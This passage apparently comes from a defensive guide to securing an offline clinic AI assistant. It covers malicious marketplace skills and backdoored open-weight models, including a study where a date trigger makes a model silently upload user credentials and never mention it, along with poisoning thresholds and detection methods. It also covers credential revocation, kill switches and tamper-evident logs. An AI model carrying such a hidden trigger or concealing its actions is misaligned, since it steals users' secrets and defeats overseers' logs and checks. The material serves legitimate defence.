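Scanners disagree widely about how many skills to flag. Those that Holzbauer and colleagues compared flagged between 3.79% and 41.93% of skills, depending on the scanner and the marketplace. The team then checked a sample of 2,887 cases that two tools had flagged, to see whether each skill fitted the software project it came from. Only 15, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. That figure applies only to flagged skills, so it isn't the share of all skills that are malicious. The sample also left out ClawHub, where the big campaign took place, and an attacker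 could get a malicious skill past this check by building a convincing project around it.

Later searches found malicious skills even in marketplaces that scan for them. *MalSkills* (2026) flagged 620 skills in seven collections, and manual review confirmed 400 as malicious. Of these, 262 were in three collections that advertise security checks. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) scanned 134,934 skills and reports 82 that appeared useful but concealed an attack.

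The clinic could scan a skill on its own laptop but would get many false alarms. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. Adding a local 8-billion-parameter model didn't solve this. For a clinic with a dozen regular jobs, it would be simpler to install no skills from public marketplaces and have a technician read the few it needs.

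Signatures would help with a weakness that Holzbauer and colleagues found. Some marketplaces fetch skills from their authors' pages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, instead of storing copies. If an author abandons a username, somebody else may be able to register it and replace the skill. The team found 121 skills exposed in this way, one of which had 2,032 downloads. A new owner wouldn't have the original author's private key, so a laptop that checked signatures would reject the replacement.

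### Hidden behaviour in downloaded models

A publisher can also hide an attack in the model itself, such as a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only under a certain condition, called the trigger. Buterin points out that almost all open models are open-weight but not open-source, so users can run them but can't check how the publisher trained them.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, built such models to see whether users would notice. They generated about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant completes programming tasks, and made two versions of each. The clean version had a system date before 2026, while the poisoned version had a date in 2026 and one extra tool call that uploaded the user's credentials to an outside address. The assistant's written reply was the same in both.

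After training on these examples, versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters made the hidden call in at least 99.6% of requests dated 2026 and at most 0.6% of the others. In the main test, their replies never mentioned the call. When the original model was shown the same call in its history, it mentioned it more than 90% of the time. The poisoned models had learned not to mention the call because no reply in their training data described the upload.

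In 161 training runs, only about 1,000 poisoned examples were usually enough to plant the backdoor, though fewer than 750 never were. Adding more clean examples didn't prevent the backdoor and made it harder to notice, because models trained on more poisoned than clean examples often made the hidden call without the trigger.

The team tried four ways to detect the backdoor:

| Method | What the defender needs | Result |
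|---|---|---|
| Check each tool call before it runs | Only the calls | Caught every hidden call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones |
| Make the model's choices very random and watch for the call | The weights and a way to recognise the call | The call appeared in 2 to 4% of ordinary requests, but never in a clean model |
| Measure how far training moved the weights | A clean model trained in the same way | The poisoned models moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far |
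| Run safety and factual benchmarks | The benchmarks and a clean model | Did not detect the backdoor |

The first method suits the clinic best. A classifier with 66 million parameters checks every call in about 4 ms and passes the riskiest to a 2-billion-parameter model, which uses the conversation to judge whether the user's request justifies the call. At 1,000 calls a week, the clinic could expect about 17 false alarms. A smaller second model, with 0.8 billion parameters, missed two hidden calls that the classifier had caught.

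However, every hidden call in the test was the same upload command, which the clinic's list of permitted addresses would block anyway. A backdoor that changed an order from 10 pens to 200 would be harder to spot because the call would look like ordinary work, and the clinic would again depend on its quantity limits. The test also covered only one trigger and one family of small models.

Before installing a new model, the technician could set the test machine's clock forward a year or two. This would expose a simple date trigger like the one in the study, but the trigger could also be a place, a topic or a supplier's name, and nobody can test every possible trigger.

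*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to narrow the search for a hidden trigger. One of its test models repeats a hateful sentence whenever a prompt begins with "DEPLOYMENT" in a special format. The method ranked phrases about deployment highest, although none of them set off the behaviour. The ranking gives an investigator a good clue to the trigger, but a clinic would need an expert to follow it up.

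A clinic that gets a model from its original developer can still end up with a backdoor if it downloads a smaller, rounded version that someone else made. Pallakonda and colleagues warn that whoever makes these versions has the same opportunity to alter the model as the developer. The clinic should therefore prefer a 4-bit file signed by the developer, or have a trusted technician do the rounding.

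### Withdrawing access from an agent nobody can reach

If someone discovers that North Clinic's assistant is compromised, the other clinics and suppliers need to stop accepting its requests. On a connected network, a central service can notify them within seconds. Meyer and Larmanjat imagine instantly revoking the credentials of an agent that tries to export forbidden data. They also say operators must be able to patch or halt rogue agents in disconnected environments, but they don't explain how.

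A credential is a signed statement that a key belongs to North's assistant and that the assistant may do certain things, such as place orders, until a set date. The simplest way to limit the damage is to have the credential expire soon. The table applies if each clinic renews its credential every day while it has a connection.

| Credential lasts | Longest a compromised agent can use it without reconnecting | Honest clinic cut off for 7 days | Honest clinic cut off for 21 days |
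|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | Loses access for 6 to 7 days | Loses access for 20 to 21 days |
| 10 days | 10 days | Keeps access | Loses access for 11 to 12 days |
| 30 days | 30 days | Keeps access | Keeps access |

No single credential lifetime suits both a compromised agent that stays offline and an uncompromised one with a broken connection, because the other clinics can't tell them apart. The clinics could set a different lifetime for each permission, for example 30 days for reading the shared stock list and 10 days for ordering expensive medicines. Staff should also be able to order by telephone, so that an expired credential never leaves a patient without insulin.

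Credential expiry also has limits. If nobody notices that the assistant has been compromised, it can renew its credential every time it connects. The receiving clinic has to check the expiry date against its own clock, which may be wrong after months offline. An expired credential also doesn't stop the assistant from changing files on its own laptop, where it may not need a credential.

A revocation list can cancel a credential before it expires. It is a signed, numbered list of credentials that clinics should no longer accept. Whenever two clinics make contact, the one with the newer list passes it on. A thousand 16-byte entries take up 16 KB, so even a slow radio link can carry them, and a courier can take the list to clinics that are out of range. A compromised machine that relays the list can't forge an entry, but it can withhold the list. If South Clinic can reach only North, and North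 is compromised, South may go on trusting it for weeks. South could refuse large orders whenever its list is more than ten days old, but this would again block honest clinics during a long outage.

Another option is to require several clinics to approve an important action. If three of the five must sign every order above a certain value, an attacker who controls two of them can't place one. The clinic making the request can sign it too, so it has to reach at least two of the other four. If each is independently reachable with probability p, the chance of this is:

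1 − (1 − p)⁴ − 4p(1 − p)³

That chance is 97% when each is reachable 80% of the time, 69% at 50%, and zero when the clinic is completely cut off. The signatures should come from people, because five identical assistants might all follow the same injection. When the whole valley is offline, the same rule could let three clinics extend a neighbour's credential one day at a time.

Only a physical stop works without a network or another clinic. A switch could cut the assistant's network connection and its control over equipment, while leaving the vaccine fridge running on its own controller. The switch has to act directly on the hardware, because a deceived model may not follow a typed instruction to stop. But someone in the room has to notice the problem, and the switch can't recall orders already sent or stop anyone from using a stolen laptop elsewhere.

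The four methods are useful at different times. The switch stops an attack that staff can see, approval by several clinics prevents the most serious mistakes, the list warns neighbours, and the expiry date limits the damage when the warning doesn't arrive. Ten-day credentials would be a reasonable starting point for a valley where most outages last less than a week.

### Logs that show tampering

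To find out what a compromised assistant did, staff need a record that the assistant couldn't secretly rewrite. Most of the agents that Pirch and colleagues tested had no such record. The process that runs tool calls should keep the log outside the assistant's sandbox and record each exact call, the document that preceded it and the name of anyone who approved it.

A hash chain makes later changes visible. Each entry gets a code calculated from its own contents and the code before it:

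hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Here H is a cryptographic hash function and hₙ is the code for entry n. If an attacker changes Monday's order from 200 pens to 10, Monday's code changes, and so does every code after it.

An attacker who takes over the laptop could recalculate all the codes or delete the most recent entries. To expose this, the clinic can send its latest code and the number of entries to its neighbours every evening. The code is only 32 bytes long and doesn't reveal the patient records in the log. If the laptop is completely cut off, a nurse can print the code or copy it into a paper notebook. An attacker can then rewrite only the entries made since the last copy without being detected, though a compromised laptop can still record false entries from then on.

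Staff can review much of the log without a connection. They can see which letter came before an unusual order, which calls the policy engine refused, and whether the number of boxes on the shelf matches the stock list. They should do this while people still remember the week's events.

The clinic has to reconnect before it can confirm which orders its supplier received, compare its log with those of distant clinics, and learn whether a publisher has withdrawn a skill or reported a stolen signing key. If the clinic learns that a key was stolen in March, staff have to review every update signed with it since then, including those that passed all their checks.
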